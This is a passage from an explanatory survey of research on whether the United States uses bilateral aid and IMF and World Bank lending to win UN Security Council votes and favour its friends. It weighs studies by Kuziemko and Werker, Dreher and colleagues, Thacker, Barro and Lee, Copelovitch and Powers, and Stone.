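Uzonyi's result weakens the claim that elections are close to random, but it undermines the lending studies less than it may seem to. His data cover governments that give aid, most of them rich, while Kuziemko and Werker excluded rich countries and the IMF effect appears only in low- and middle-income ones. In uncontested elections, about three-quarters of the total, he found no significant link between winning and the aid a country gave within its own regional group. He also found that giving aid helped countries win seats only after the Cold War.

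But a government can spend years raising its profile before it wins a seat, as Turkey did. If that also made lenders more generous, researchers would mistake the extra lending for an effect of membership. Kuziemko and Werker tested for this and found no rise in US aid in the year before the election, but their estimate is compatible with anything from a 36 percent fall to a 43 percent rise. The drop in aid after the term is stronger evidence that membership itself matters, because members cannot choose when to leave.

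### Why pay for a vote that rarely decides anything

Temporary members have almost no formal voting power. Barry O'Neill (1996) calculated it using the Shapley-Shubik index, which considers every possible order in which the 15 members could agree to a resolution one at a time. In each order, the decisive member is the one whose agreement gives the resolution enough votes to pass. A member's index is the share of orders in which it is decisive.

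A temporary member is decisive only if it agrees ninth, after all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine temporary ones. There are 84 ways to choose those three, 8! ways to order the eight members who agree first, and 6! ways to order the six who come last. (8! means 8 × 7 × 6 and so on, down to 1.) Dividing by all the possible orders of 15 members gives the index:

84 × 8! × 6! / 15! ≈ 0.0019

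Each temporary member has under 0.2 percent of the power, and all ten together have less than 2 percent. Each permanent member has 19.6 percent, about 105 times as much as a temporary one.

The calculation treats all orders as equally likely, so it mostly reflects the permanent members' vetoes. Once all five permanent members support a resolution, its sponsors need four of the ten temporary members, and the same method gives each of the ten 10 percent of the remaining power. If China abstains, the sponsors need five. A great power has most reason to seek votes when no permanent member will veto the resolution, and in that case temporary members matter far more than O'Neill's figures suggest.

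Sponsors may also want more votes than they need. Dreher and colleagues argue that extra votes, especially cheap ones, are useful insurance against a last-minute defection. Even if all ten temporary members received the $45 million that Kuziemko and Werker estimate for an important year, the total would be $450 million, which is little compared with the cost of a war.

A wide majority may also make military action look more legitimate. Terrence Chapman and Dan Reiter found that when the United States used force, Security Council support raised the president's approval rating by up to nine points. If a president wants near-unanimity, even votes that don't decide the outcome have some value.

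Dreher and colleagues suggest that the IMF's large shareholders want Security Council members to owe them favors as insurance, before any important vote comes up. This could also explain why IMF programs did not increase more in eventful years, since members would get programs in quiet years as well. But it makes the vote-buying theory harder to disprove, because the theory could then explain either a larger effect in eventful years or no difference.

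It is also unclear whether the United States and its allies offer help to new members or new members apply to the IMF more often because they expect approval. The lending data look the same either way.

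## Whether the money buys votes, and why it goes through international organizations

Kuziemko and Werker, and the IMF and World Bank studies that followed, recorded which countries sat on the Security Council but not how they voted. A member might receive money because it is prominent, or as a reward for votes it would have cast anyway. If the United States is paying for support, the extra money should go to members that vote with it and not to those that oppose it.

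### Adding the votes

*Buying Votes and International Organizations* (Dreher and Vreeland 2011) tested whether IMF loans bought votes in the UN Security Council between 1951 and 2004. Dreher and Vreeland collected the votes on 1,489 resolutions that passed, 165 that a permanent member vetoed and 18 that won too few votes. For each temporary member in each year, they calculated how often it voted with the United States, ignoring abstentions and absences. The average was 91 percent.

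Their equation contains one variable for holding a seat and another for the share of votes cast with the United States. In the model for loan size, the coefficients were −1.71 and 2.09, so a seat changed a country's logged loan by:

−1.71 + 2.09 × share of votes cast with the United States

A member that agreed on every vote would have received loans about 46 percent larger than those of a comparable country off the Council, while one that agreed on 70 percent would have received loans about 22 percent smaller. At about 82 percent agreement, the loans would have been the same size.

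However, this result depends on Yemen. In 1990 Yemen voted against the resolution that authorized force to expel Iraq from Kuwait. US Secretary of State James Baker called it the most expensive vote Yemen had ever cast, the United States cut all of its $70 million in aid, and Yemen received no IMF loan until 1996. Excluding Yemen's votes in 1990 and 1991 makes the estimated reward for agreeing with the United States unreliable.

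The evidence of a penalty for voting against the United States holds up better. Dreher and Vreeland found that members that opposed it were less likely to have an IMF program, and Yemen did not drive this result. These members' loans were also smaller, but the difference was statistically significant only when some control variables were left out. Votes with or against Russia made no difference, which makes sense because the Soviet Union never joined the IMF and Russia has few votes there.

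The fullest study came in 2022 from Dreher, Lang and colleagues, in *Bilateral or Multilateral?*. They compiled 36,550 individual votes on 2,530 Council decisions from 1946 to 2015 and compared them with US aid, IMF loans and World Bank loans from 1960 to 2015. Because members rarely dissent, they sorted temporary members into two groups for each year:

yᵢₜ = β₁ · Allᵢₜ + β₂ · NotAllᵢₜ + controls + αᵢ + δₜ + εᵢₜ

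All equals 1 if country i was a temporary member that year and voted with the United States on every decision. NotAll equals 1 if it was a temporary member that year and disagreed at least once. Both are 0 for countries not on the Council, so β₁ and β₂ compare each group with non-members. The equation includes country and year fixed effects and controls for income, population and, for IMF loans, past IMF programs.

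| Money received | Always voted with the US | Disagreed at least once | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aid | +42% | +1% | 0.037 |
| IMF loans | +51% | −20% | 0.008 |
| World Bank loans | +51% | +16% | 0.132 |

All three increases for loyal members are statistically significant, but none of the changes for dissenters are significant. The World Bank evidence is weaker because the gap between loyal members and dissenters could easily be due to chance. The Bank may reward membership whether or not a country votes with the United States.

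Most countries have no IMF program in a given year, and the paper, like Kuziemko and Werker's, adjusts the amounts so that it can take the logarithm of zero. A few new loans can then move the average a lot. In an earlier version of the paper, *Buying Votes and International Organizations*, Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2018) found that among members politically distant from the United States, those that always voted with it were more likely to have an IMF program. But countries already in a program did not get larger loans, and loyal members did not draw significantly more money from the IMF. The "51 percent" therefore mostly reflects more programs, as in the earlier studies of membership.

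The versions also differ in emphasis. The 2011 paper covers only the IMF. The 2018 version mainly covers US aid and the IMF and reports a similar result for the World Bank as a robustness check. The 2022 version adds the World Bank to the main analysis, where the comparison between loyal members and dissenters is inconclusive.

The votes also help explain why the membership studies found no larger IMF effect in years when the Council was in the news. In the 2018 version, members that always voted with the United States received 62 percent more US aid and almost 78 percent more in IMF loans in eventful years, but neither increase was significant in quiet years.

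Dreher and colleagues also looked at two lenders over which the United States has much less influence, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development and the Islamic Development Bank. Members that voted with the United States got no extra money from either. If these members were simply better at attracting loans, both banks should have lent them more too.

### How much agreement proves

The Council adopts most resolutions unanimously, so a country can vote with the United States all year without conceding anything. In the 2018 data, temporary members never disagreed with the United States in 321 of 620 member-years. Some of those governments may have sold their votes, but others probably served in years when they had no reason to disagree. This split also groups countries that disagreed once with persistent opponents.

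The authors reply that unanimity is itself valuable, citing Christoph Mikulaschek's finding that a unanimous resolution raises US public support for using force by 6 to 10 percentage points more than one that passes with dissent. Diplomats also bargain over drafts before they vote, so a unanimous result may conceal both payments and concessions. This is a good reason to count every dissent, but it doesn't show which agreeing countries were paid.

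A finer measure gives mixed results. In the 2018 version, Dreher and colleagues dropped unanimous decisions and calculated the share of the remaining votes that each member cast against the United States. US aid fell as that share rose, but the relationship with IMF loans was not statistically significant. The 2022 paper reports that its findings hold with a continuous measure, and without resolutions about Israel, on which the United States is often isolated.

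A bigger difficulty is that governments choose how to vote. Turn-taking may make the timing of a seat close to random, but a government's turn toward the West could lead it both to agree with Washington more often and to qualify for an IMF program. Controlling for agreement with the United States in the General Assembly the year before hardly changes the estimates, but the study still presents its results as associations. The data also don't show whether each vote came before or after the money, so the study cannot distinguish a bribe from a reward.

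The voting data strengthen the case that the United States uses aid and IMF programs to reward support. Money is more closely tied to voting with the United States than to membership, and the pattern is absent where US influence is weak. But the data do not show how many votes the money changed.

### Friends get aid, others get loans

One explanation for why a government would pay through the IMF when it has its own aid budget builds on a 1986 argument by the economist Roland Vaubel that international organizations do their members' "dirty work". In this account, a US president who wants an unfriendly government's vote expects voters and political rivals to object to paying that government. A loan from the IMF or the World Bank conceals who arranged the favor. The president therefore gives US aid to friendly governments and uses the IMF and World Bank for countries that would be embarrassing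 to support openly.

If this is right, a country's past relations with the United States should determine which kind of money its loyalty brings. The 2018 version measured those relations by how often a country had agreed with the United States in the General Assembly two to five years earlier. For members that always voted with the United States on the Council, the estimated changes in logged money were:

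- IMF loans: 0.897 − 1.541 × past agreement
- US aid: −0.373 + 1.959 × past agreement

Suppose Verania and Kaldoria, the two invented countries, both join the Council and vote with the United States every time. Verania had agreed with it in half of the General Assembly's votes, so its US aid rises by about 83 percent and its IMF loans by only 13 percent. Kaldoria had agreed in a tenth of them, so its IMF loans more than double, while its US aid falls by about 16 percent. This contrast is less certain than it looks, because the slope for IMF loans is significant only at the 10 percent level.

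The 2022 paper found the same split with other measures. Among loyal members that had received no US aid in the years before their term, IMF loans rose by more than 200 percent and World Bank loans by more than 150 percent, but US aid did not rise. For regular aid recipients, the reverse was true. About four-fifths of the country-years in the data had some US aid, so the large loan estimates probably rest on few countries.

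Some cases fit the theory. Ecuador's president had reversed many of his country's pro-American policies before it joined the Council in 1991. US aid then fell, IMF commitments rose from $55 million to $75 million, and Ecuador backed the United States on 12 resolutions about Iraq and abstained on two. Bangladesh, a member in 1979 and 1980, also seems to fit. US aid fell in 1979, while IMF commitments rose from nothing to $85 million that year and $400 million the next. Cuba is a weaker example. It is described as a hostile member that received nothing from anyone, but it had left the IMF and the World Bank in the 1960s and could not have borrowed from them.

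Tanzania is an example of how easily one case can support different explanations. Dreher and Vreeland cited its lenient 1975 IMF program as a likely example of buying support through the IMF. The 2022 paper treats Tanzania as a friendly country rewarded with US aid, which rose from $38 million to $116 million, and notes that the IMF loan was only about $10 million.

The 2011 results also fit poorly with the later theory. In the 2011 paper, friends of the United States that voted against it got smaller IMF loans, countries in the middle were less likely to get programs, and the IMF did not appear to treat distant countries differently according to their votes. The later studies find that distant countries gain the most from agreeing with the United States. The IMF could both punish disloyal friends and reward cooperative opponents, but the 2011 paper found no sign of the rewards.

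### Whether secrecy explains the pattern

The argument depends on American voters objecting to aid for unfriendly governments, and there is some evidence that they do. A 2017 poll by Steven Kull found that Americans support strategic aid less than any other kind. Gallup surveys show that they view countries that vote with the United States in the General Assembly more favorably, with a correlation of 0.70. From 1983 to 1990, US law restricted aid to countries that consistently opposed US positions at the UN, and the State Department reports to Congress on how each country votes. But Kull's finding concerns strategic aid in general, so it also gives a president some reason to hide payments to friendly governments.

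The argument also depends on loans being hard to trace to the US government. Voters seem to know little about the IMF. In 2016, newspapers took at face value a threat by its managing director, Christine Lagarde, to pull out of Greece's bailout, although she could hardly have done so against the wishes of the IMF's largest shareholders. George Ingram, a former senior staff member of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has written that US help for corrupt, uncooperative or autocratic governments typically goes through private channels or multilateral organizations.

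Some of the studies' own examples count against the idea that this money is hidden from voters. After Congress turned against aid to Russia, US aid fell from $2.5 billion in 1994 to about half a billion a year in 1996–1998, while the IMF approved ever larger loans. This looks like a switch from US aid to IMF loans, but it was not hidden, since President Clinton said publicly that he strongly supported the IMF's lending. The World Bank's $140 million loan to China was not secret either. Representative Henry Gonzalez told the House in January 1991 that the administration had unblocked it immediately after the Council vote on force against Iraq. Ordinary voters may still notice such loans less than aid, but none of these studies measured whether they do.

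Two other motives could produce the same split without any intent to deceive voters. Shareholders may prefer the IMF for governments they don't trust, because its instalments and reviews give them continuing control. Ingram's remark may also reflect a fear that corrupt officials would steal direct aid. The United States pays only a fraction of an IMF loan, but this would be just as attractive when the recipient is a friend, so cost may matter less than control.

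Finally, according to the theory, governments rarely use the lenders this way, because frequent interference would ruin the lenders' reputation for neutrality and make them useless as cover. This would explain why multilateral aid looks less political on average than bilateral aid, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, because finding little influence in most loans would be consistent with it. The evidence for a difference between friends and others is stronger than the evidence that secrecy causes it.

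### What happens to the recipients

Money given for a vote may do little for the country that receives it. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2010), in *The Pernicious Consequences of UN Security Council Membership*, found that temporary members grew more slowly, became less democratic and restricted the press more than comparable countries. In a 2009 working paper, *Selling Out on the UN Security Council*, they estimated that members' economies lost 3.5 percent relative to those of countries not elected, over the two-year term and the two years after it. They attribute this to leaders who trade policy for aid and use the money to stay in power, especially where they depend on a small group of supporters.

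Bashir and Lim objected that members whose aid did not rise also did badly, which is a serious problem for the claim that aid does the damage. They found that the harm was greatest in non-democracies. A great power might still do harm through loans, security guarantees or diplomatic help that aid figures miss, or the harm might come from some other effect of a seat.

Axel Dreher, Vera Eichenauer and Kai Gehring asked in 2018 whether aid works less well when donors give it for political reasons. They found that aid committed during a country's Council term did less for growth than other aid. The result also held within Africa, where countries follow the rotation of seats most strictly. This is better evidence about politically motivated aid, but it implies that such aid helps less, not necessarily that it does harm.

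A seat may also have advantages that growth figures don't measure. Smith and Vreeland (2023) argue in *UN Security Council membership* that elected members gain the attention and protection of great powers, and find that members get into fewer militarized disputes.

Investors might also treat a politically connected loan differently. Oriola and Saadaoui (2026), in *Geopolitical Alignment and the Catalytic Effects of International Financial Institution Lending*, studied monthly data on 119 countries from 1993 to 2019. They found no significant average change in exchange rates, share prices or government borrowing costs after IMF loans to Council members. But they report that currencies strengthened after loans to members whose General Assembly votes were closer to those of the United States, and weakened after loans to members whose votes were closer to Russia's. They suggest that investors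 expect stricter enforcement when the IMF's largest shareholder is close to the borrower.

This evidence is thin. The US result is significant only at the 10 percent level, and the paper describes both results as only marginally robust. It has very few cases, with 16 IMF approvals for sitting members in one table and 21 in the text. The direction of the effect is also in doubt. The paper defines the exchange-rate variable so that a rise means a weaker currency. On that definition, its estimates imply that inflation strengthens a currency, but it reports that inflation weakens it. If the variable was actually coded the other way round, the findings for the United States and Russia would be reversed.

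## Whether countries close to the United States get better terms from the IMF

Only ten countries hold temporary Council seats at any time, and most IMF loans go to governments without one. So researchers have also asked whether close ties to the United States bring a country more loans, larger loans or lighter conditions. The evidence on this question is older and more contested than the evidence on Council seats.

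### Being close and moving closer

The earliest systematic test is Thacker's *The High Politics of IMF Lending* (1999). It examines whether each of 87 developing countries received one of the IMF's two standard types of loan in a given year from 1985 to 1994.

Thacker's study measures a country's closeness to the United States by its record on the ten to fifteen General Assembly votes each year that the US State Department considers important and lobbies other governments on. A country scores 1 for each vote with the United States, 0 for each vote against and 0.5 for an abstention or absence. Its score for the year is the average.

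Thacker used the score to distinguish between two possibilities. If the IMF favors friends of the United States, countries with high scores should get more loans. If it rewards governments for changing sides, countries whose scores have just risen should get more loans, whatever their starting point. Some Cold War cases suggested that changing sides mattered. Hungary, Romania and Yugoslavia, which had distanced themselves from Moscow, were among the IMF's fifteen largest borrowers between 1952 and 1984, while the more loyal Czechoslovakia and Poland received nothing.

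A rise in a country's score clearly made a loan more likely, but the level of the score had no statistically significant effect. If a country switched one key vote in ten to the American side, its odds of getting a loan rose by about a third. The table gives some estimated probabilities, with every economic variable held at its average.

| Score two years before | Score the year before | Chance of a loan |
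|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 5.3% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.9% |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 17.8% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 21.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 14.7% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 8.0% |

A government that moved from total opposition to neutrality had a better chance than one that always voted with the United States. That is a large move, since the standard deviation of the yearly change was about 0.16. A rise of 0.16 increases the chance for a country in the middle from 9.9 percent to about 14 percent.

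When Thacker split the period at the end of the Cold War, he found that a rising score for closeness to the United States helped countries in both halves, but a high score helped only from 1990 onward. He concluded that the United States had begun to reward countries that were already close to it as well as those moving closer, and that it seemed to have politicized the IMF further. His estimates are too imprecise to establish this. The coefficient on the score was 0.60 before 1990 and 3.12 afterwards, with standard errors of 0.96 and 1.51. If the true effect had not changed, a difference at least that large would still arise by chance about one time in six.

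The design also has gaps that later studies tried to fill. It has no country or year fixed effects. The State Department's list changes every year, so the score, like raw agreement, can change with the agenda even when a country's positions do not. That would distort the result if the IMF happened to lend more than usual after a year with more popular resolutions.

*Models of IMF lending* reports Erica Gould's objection that the IMF may simply be lending to countries that are reforming or democratizing. Thacker had already controlled for democracy, budget deficits, money growth and openness to trade. None of these had a significant effect, and the effect of a rising score remained. This is a fair reply, but it may not settle the matter. Missing data cut the sample by about 40 percent, and the IMF can lend on the strength of promised reforms before they appear in the statistics.

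### American friends or European friends

Barro and Lee studied a longer span, 1975–1999, in *IMF Programs* (2003), a working paper that became a journal article in 2005. They divided those years into five-year periods and covered 130 countries, for a total of 613 observations. For each country and period, they recorded whether the IMF approved a new loan, how much of the period the country spent in a program, and how much it owed the IMF as a share of national income. Like Thacker, they left out the IMF's subsidized loans to the poorest countries.

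Their measure of political closeness was the share of all recorded General Assembly votes on which a country and the United States voted identically. They also included trade with the United States, the country's IMF quota, and the number of its citizens among the IMF's professional staff. An increase of one standard deviation in each (measured in logarithms) went with the following increases in IMF loans outstanding:

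- quota: 1.2 percent of national income
- trade with the United States: 0.25 percent
- UN voting with the United States: 0.22 percent
- nationals on the IMF staff: 0.21 percent

These effects look very large beside the average country's debt to the IMF, which was 0.3 percent of its national income, but they are probably smaller in practice. Most observations are zeros, and the Tobit model that Barro and Lee used estimates an underlying tendency to borrow, which can be below zero. If the figures describe that tendency, the effect on the average loan would be somewhat less than half as large, because only about 43 percent of the observations had any loan outstanding. The quota result is also weak evidence of informal influence, since a country's quota partly determines how much it may borrow.

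The link between voting with the United States at the UN and loan size was significant only at the 10 percent level. When Barro and Lee added the same measure for France, Germany and the United Kingdom, voting with those three countries was associated with larger loans, and voting with the United States no longer had a significant effect. Trade with the United States still had a significant effect.

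This doesn't prove that Europe has more influence than the United States, because the two voting measures had a correlation of 0.7 to 0.8, which makes their effects hard to separate in a regression.

Barro and Lee also looked for an effect of moving closer to the United States and did not find one. Unlike Thacker, they counted all votes, not only the key ones, and used five-year periods, in which a quick reward for a changed vote would be hard to see. Their result does not directly contradict his, but it suggests that his finding may depend on how he measured votes.

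In work published in 2010, Mark Copelovitch argued that IMF lending depends partly on how far the interests of its five largest shareholders overlap. In his account, the five jointly control the IMF and can secure a generous loan for a borrower in which they all have a strong interest. The staff have more freedom to decide when the five disagree or have little at stake.

The five disagreed over Mexico again in 1995, after Britain and Germany had delayed its 1989 increase. When the peso collapsed, the United States wanted a large loan, while the Europeans wanted a smaller one and a bigger contribution from Washington. This time the IMF approved $17.8 billion, or 688 percent of Mexico's quota, an unprecedented amount at the time. Barro and Lee report that the Clinton administration pressed so hard for speed that directors did not get the usual minimum notice, and that some European directors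 abstained in protest.

That looks like a plain case of US dominance, but Copelovitch and Powers explain it differently. The administration had proposed a $40 billion rescue of its own, Congress resisted, and the Treasury could find only $20 billion. They argue that the other shareholders agreed to lend more because they could see that the United States could not. Both explanations fit the known events. They differ on why the Europeans gave way, which cannot be inferred from the size of the loan.

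### Money owed to American banks

A government may also be important to the United States because it owes money to American banks. Thacker could not find adequate data on bank lending, but he tested related measures. US exports to a country, US investment there and the total size of its public debt made no significant difference to its chance of a loan.

Thomas Oatley and Jason Yackee found in 2004 that the IMF lent more to countries that owed more to American commercial banks. J. Lawrence Broz and Michael Hawes reached a similar conclusion in 2006. The banks have a motive to lobby for IMF loans, since a country that receives one is less likely to default on its debts to them. Studies have found that banks' share prices rose when the IMF rescued countries that owed them a lot.

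The link between bank debt and IMF lending has possible explanations other than lobbying. A country with large debts to American banks usually owes money to European and Japanese banks as well, and the IMF may lend to it because a default might endanger the whole financial system. The banks' lending may also follow from the IMF's decisions. In several cases in the 1980s, the IMF held back its own money until the large commercial banks in the United States and Europe had promised new loans, which would make bank lending and IMF lending rise together.

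### Changing the controls and the measure

Extreme bounds analysis tests how solid a result is by rerunning a regression with many combinations of control variables and checking how often the result holds up. In 2005, Jan-Egbert Sturm, Helge Berger and Jakob de Haan applied it to IMF lending between 1971 and 2000. Most of the economic explanations held up and most of the political ones did not, and politics seemed to matter more for whether a country signed an agreement than for how much money it drew. Christoph Moser and Sturm repeated the exercise in 2011 for 1990–2009 and found that some political variables held up, along with some economic ones.

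In an October 2021 conference paper, Copelovitch and Powers instead changed the measure of closeness. They began with simple correlations for IMF programs from the early 1980s onward. The correlation between a country's distance from the United States in UN votes and the size of its loan relative to national income was −0.07. Favoritism would make this correlation negative, but a correlation of −0.07 accounts for only about half of one percent of the variation in loan size. Favoritism would also make the correlation between distance and the weighted number of conditions positive, but it was −0.03.

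These two figures are weak evidence against US influence. They don't account for how severe each country's problems were, and they leave out countries that received no loan. Countries close to the United States may borrow early, when their problems are mild and call for small loans. If US pressure made those loans somewhat larger, they could end up the same size as other countries' loans, and the correlation would be close to zero.

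The regressions are a better test because they include country fixed effects and control for population, national income, type of government and past IMF programs. Copelovitch and Powers measured a country's distance from the United States in four ways: UN votes, treaties joined, memberships in international organizations, and memberships in "interventionist" organizations only, meaning those with some power to settle disputes or put pressure on members. They calculated the average distance from the five large shareholders in the same ways. The table shows the change associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in distance, calculated from their coefficients. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5 percent level.

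| Measure of distance | Distance from | Chance of a new program | Loan size | Weighted conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN votes | United States | −3.4 points | −1% | +9.8* |
| UN votes | Five shareholders | −4.5 points* | −3% | +5.4 |
| Treaties | United States | +5.7 points* | +62%* | +10.4* |
| Treaties | Five shareholders | −0.4 points | +11% | +11.8* |
| Organizations | United States | +2.3 points | −11% | −3.1 |
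| Organizations | Five shareholders | +0.7 points | −35% | −9.6 |
| Interventionist organizations | United States | −1.3 points | −5% | +25.8* |
| Interventionist organizations | Five shareholders | −0.9 points | −12% | +25.6* |

If the IMF favors friends of the United States, countries more politically distant from it should get fewer programs, smaller loans and more conditions. The evidence that friends get larger loans is poor. None of the four measures of distance is associated with significantly smaller loans, and greater distance on the treaty measure is associated with much larger ones. Greater distance on the UN measure is associated with fewer new programs, but this result is significant only at the 10 percent level, and the treaty measure has the opposite sign.

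The results for loan conditions are different. On three of the four measures, countries further from the United States had significantly more conditions. Copelovitch and Powers acknowledge that this is where their results come closest to the usual view, although two of those three measures give almost the same result for distance from the five shareholders together. They put less weight on the fact that, with the UN measure, average distance from the five predicts new programs better than distance from the United States does, but predicts conditions less well.

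The regressions also include a variable for Council seats. Countries that had held a seat the year before were no more likely to start a program and did not get larger loans, but their programs carried about 9 fewer weighted conditions when closeness was measured by UN votes. The results on conditions and loan size agree with earlier work. The result on starting programs does not support the finding that members get more programs, although that finding concerned being in a program at any time during the year, not starting one.

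The treaty results are the strongest evidence against the usual view, so it matters whether treaties are a good measure of friendship with the United States. Copelovitch and Powers argue that they are better than UN votes, because a treaty binds a government for years and a General Assembly vote has few consequences for it. But the United States has stayed out of some treaties that nearly every other state has joined, such as the Convention on the Rights of the Child. A country may therefore look distant from the United States simply because it joins treaties readily, which few people would consider unfriendly.

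The regressions for treaties and for UN votes use different samples, because the treaty data stop in 2009 and cover fewer countries. This may explain some of the difference in their results. Treaty memberships also change slowly, and the equation has no year effects. If treaty distances and IMF lending both drifted in one direction over several decades, the regression could show a relationship between them even if neither affected the other.

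The estimates that show no effect are often imprecise. With the UN measure, the data could not rule out that a country one standard deviation further from the United States received a loan 20 percent smaller or 21 percent larger.

Despite these reservations, the criticism weakens the case for general favoritism. The evidence that countries close to the United States get larger loans seems too fragile to rely on, but the evidence on loan conditions is more consistent.

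### Help that arrives before the IMF does

A weak link between friendship and IMF loans does not necessarily mean that the United States has little influence. Copelovitch and Powers note that Washington can help a country before it asks the IMF for money. During the financial crisis of 2008–2010, the US Federal Reserve had swap lines with the central banks of Brazil, Mexico, Singapore and others, which let them obtain dollars in exchange for their own currencies. Most of the countries with swap lines, from the Federal Reserve or from other major central banks, probably did not need an IMF program. They appear in the data as important friends of the United States that received no IMF loans.

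This help could also change the loans of the countries that do go to the IMF. A country that has already received US money has a smaller financing gap for the IMF to fill, so it might get a smaller loan with fewer conditions. Friends of the United States would then get lenient terms without any informal US influence inside the IMF. This may partly explain why closeness to the United States goes with lighter conditions more consistently than with larger loans, though these studies include no direct test of this.

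Copelovitch and Powers also question whether favoritism toward friends makes sense. A friendly government would vote with the United States anyway, so buying its vote would be a waste. If the aim is to win over other governments, loans should go to countries less closely aligned with the United States, and researchers should not expect closeness to bring larger loans. This is a reasonable criticism of studies that measure only closeness, but it applies less to Thacker, who argued that the IMF rewards movement toward the United States. Vote buying is also not the only motive, since the United States might use a lenient loan to help keep a friendly government in power.

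### Shared economic beliefs

Some governments may get lenient terms because the IMF's economists trust them. Stephen Nelson tested this in a 2014 article on 486 IMF programs from 1980 to 2000. He used the education and careers of finance ministers and central bankers to estimate how many of each government's top officials shared the free-market outlook that he attributes to the IMF. Where more of them did, the IMF gave larger loans with fewer conditions and was readier to excuse missed targets.

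Professional ties between IMF staff and a country's officials are a rival explanation for much of the evidence on friendship with the United States. If Verania's reformist government appointed a finance minister who had trained alongside the IMF's economists, those economists might ask for fewer conditions because they trusted the minister. If Verania also voted with the United States at the UN, a study that measured only UN votes would attribute the lighter conditions to American influence.

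The two explanations can overlap, since the United States may have helped shape what IMF staff believe. The most useful countries for telling them apart would be those where only one applies, such as a country whose government shares the staff's beliefs but matters little to US officials, or one that US officials care about but whose finance ministry IMF economists distrust.

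## When the leading state overrides the IMF's ordinary rules

Randall Stone's theory of informal governance holds that the United States leaves most IMF programs alone and intervenes only in a few urgent cases. If so, studies that average over all borrowers would find weak and unstable effects, as they do for loan size. The theory also predicts which borrowers should benefit and when, so researchers can test it on the lending data.

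### Why the other members accept exceptions

Because membership is voluntary, Stone reasons, the IMF has to leave even its weak members better off inside than outside.

In ordinary years the largest shareholders leave programs to the staff, because they agree on long-term aims and the staff share them. But occasionally one of these governments cares more about a short-term interest in a particular country than about sound economic policy there. US officials might fear, for example, that strict conditions would bring down a friendly government. The IMF is then a convenient tool because it can raise more money than the US aid agency, act faster, and lend without a vote in Congress.

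If the other members tried to hold the United States to the ordinary rules, it could turn to good alternatives, which Stone calls outside options. It could bargain with governments one at a time or take the issue to another organization. In his 2011 book, Stone points out that the United States sidelined the UN Security Council when the Council did not support its policies in the former Yugoslavia and Iraq. If the United States bypassed the IMF, the IMF would have less money and influence, and the other members would lose more from that than from an occasional exception to the rules.

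An example with invented numbers shows how the bargain can last. Suppose IMF membership is worth 10 points a year to both the United States and Kaldoria, and that one year in ten brings an emergency in which the United States would lose 120 points by obeying the ordinary rules. If the United States always had to obey them, its average gain would be 10 − 12 = −2 points a year, so it would do better to leave.

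Suppose also that Kaldoria loses 30 points from each exception, because borrowers take IMF conditions less seriously afterwards, and that it would gain only 4 points a year from an IMF without the United States. With one exception every ten years, Kaldoria's average gain is 10 − 3 = 7 points a year, so it keeps cooperating. If the United States made exceptions in more than two years out of ten, Kaldoria's gain would fall below 4 and it would stop cooperating. The leading state can therefore keep its privilege only by using it rarely. Stone defines an organization's legitimacy as its members' willingness to take part, and frequent exceptions destroy it.

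### What the theory predicts

One prediction is that governments will delegate little power where they expect their interests to conflict permanently, because a powerful state can capture an organization with wide discretion. Stone contrasts the IMF with the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members' trade interests conflict year after year. They allow the WTO to settle disputes about existing rules but not to make new ones. Developing countries resisted even the binding dispute procedure because they expected to lose most cases. European governments have likewise given the European Union wide powers where they agree and only a small role in foreign policy.

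These examples fit the theory, but there are only three of them, and other theories fit the IMF too. The political scientist Lisa Martin argues that the IMF's staff have autonomy because the major shareholders disagree, which is nearly the opposite of Stone's explanation.

The predictions about individual loans are easier to test. American intervention should reduce the number of loan conditions, because its purpose is to help a client government. It should benefit only countries that matter to the United States, and only when they urgently need the money. Borrowers have reason to wait for a crisis before asking for American help, because Washington expects political concessions in return.

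Roland Vaubel, who argued that international organizations do their members' "dirty work", also proposed a rival theory that IMF staff try to expand their own influence. If the rival theory is right, we should expect the staff to impose the most conditions on the most desperate borrowers, who are least able to refuse.

### Suspended programs in Africa

Stone first tested these ideas on the enforcement of conditions. When a government misses its targets, the IMF usually suspends payments automatically. Political influence enters later, when the executive board decides whether to resume lending and may soften the conditions. If powerful states protect their friends, those countries' suspensions should be shorter.

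Stone (2004), in *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa*, examined monthly data on 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000. He measured their ties to the United States, France and Britain by aid, UN votes and membership in two groups with colonial roots: the Commonwealth, mostly former British colonies, and the CFA franc zone, whose currencies the French Treasury guarantees.

| Tie to a powerful state | Effect on the length of a suspension | Range of the estimate (95 percent) |
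|---|---|---|
| US aid higher by one standard deviation | Shorter | Under 1 month to 3.5 months |
| Most rather than least similar to France in UN votes | Shorter | At least 7 months |
| Membership of the CFA franc zone | About 17 months shorter | At least 6 months |
| Membership of the Commonwealth | About 12 months shorter | Two weeks to two years |

French and British aid had no significant effect, and neither did voting with the United States at the UN. Economic performance also explained little. A sharp fall in a country's foreign reserves made a suspension more likely but did not affect how long it lasted, although reserve levels are among the IMF's most common targets.

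Stone calculates that moving from the most US aid to the least would lengthen an average suspension from under six months to almost 24. This figure depends heavily on one unusual case, Egypt, which received far more US aid than any other African country. Stone describes Egypt as virtually immune from IMF conditions in the early 1990s because of its role in Middle Eastern politics.

The effects of the two postcolonial groups might instead arise because members of a currency union follow better policies and so get their programs back on track sooner. But Stone found that countries with powerful patrons had their programs suspended more often than others, which is hard to explain if their policies were better. He argues that these governments broke their promises more often because they expected a light punishment. Frequent, short suspensions could also result from small lapses that are easy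 to correct. Stone controlled for economic policy, but his variables barely predicted the length of a suspension, so they may not have captured how serious each lapse was.

Stone also found that African governments that depended on parliament lasted at least four months longer, and probably more than a year longer, when their IMF programs were in good standing. A powerful state that wanted to keep such a government in office would therefore have had a motive to get that government's loan restored. The IMF's money had no detectable effect on coup attempts.

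Africa is a difficult test of a theory about a single leading state, because France and Britain also had influence there. In his 2008 article, Stone reports that later interviews at the IMF confirmed their influence but suggested it was limited to Africa. Elsewhere the United States turned away other large members that tried to interfere, as it did with Japan in Indonesia and South Korea.

### Why programs start

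Stone's 2008 article, *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*, covers the 96 countries that had IMF programs between 1992 and 2002. He used IMF records to sort conditions into 19 categories, such as limits on public debt, bank reform and privatization, and counted how many categories the IMF checked at each test date. The average program had conditions in six categories at the next review. The count measures how much of a government's policy a program covers, so five separate demands about banks count as one. It excludes prior actions.

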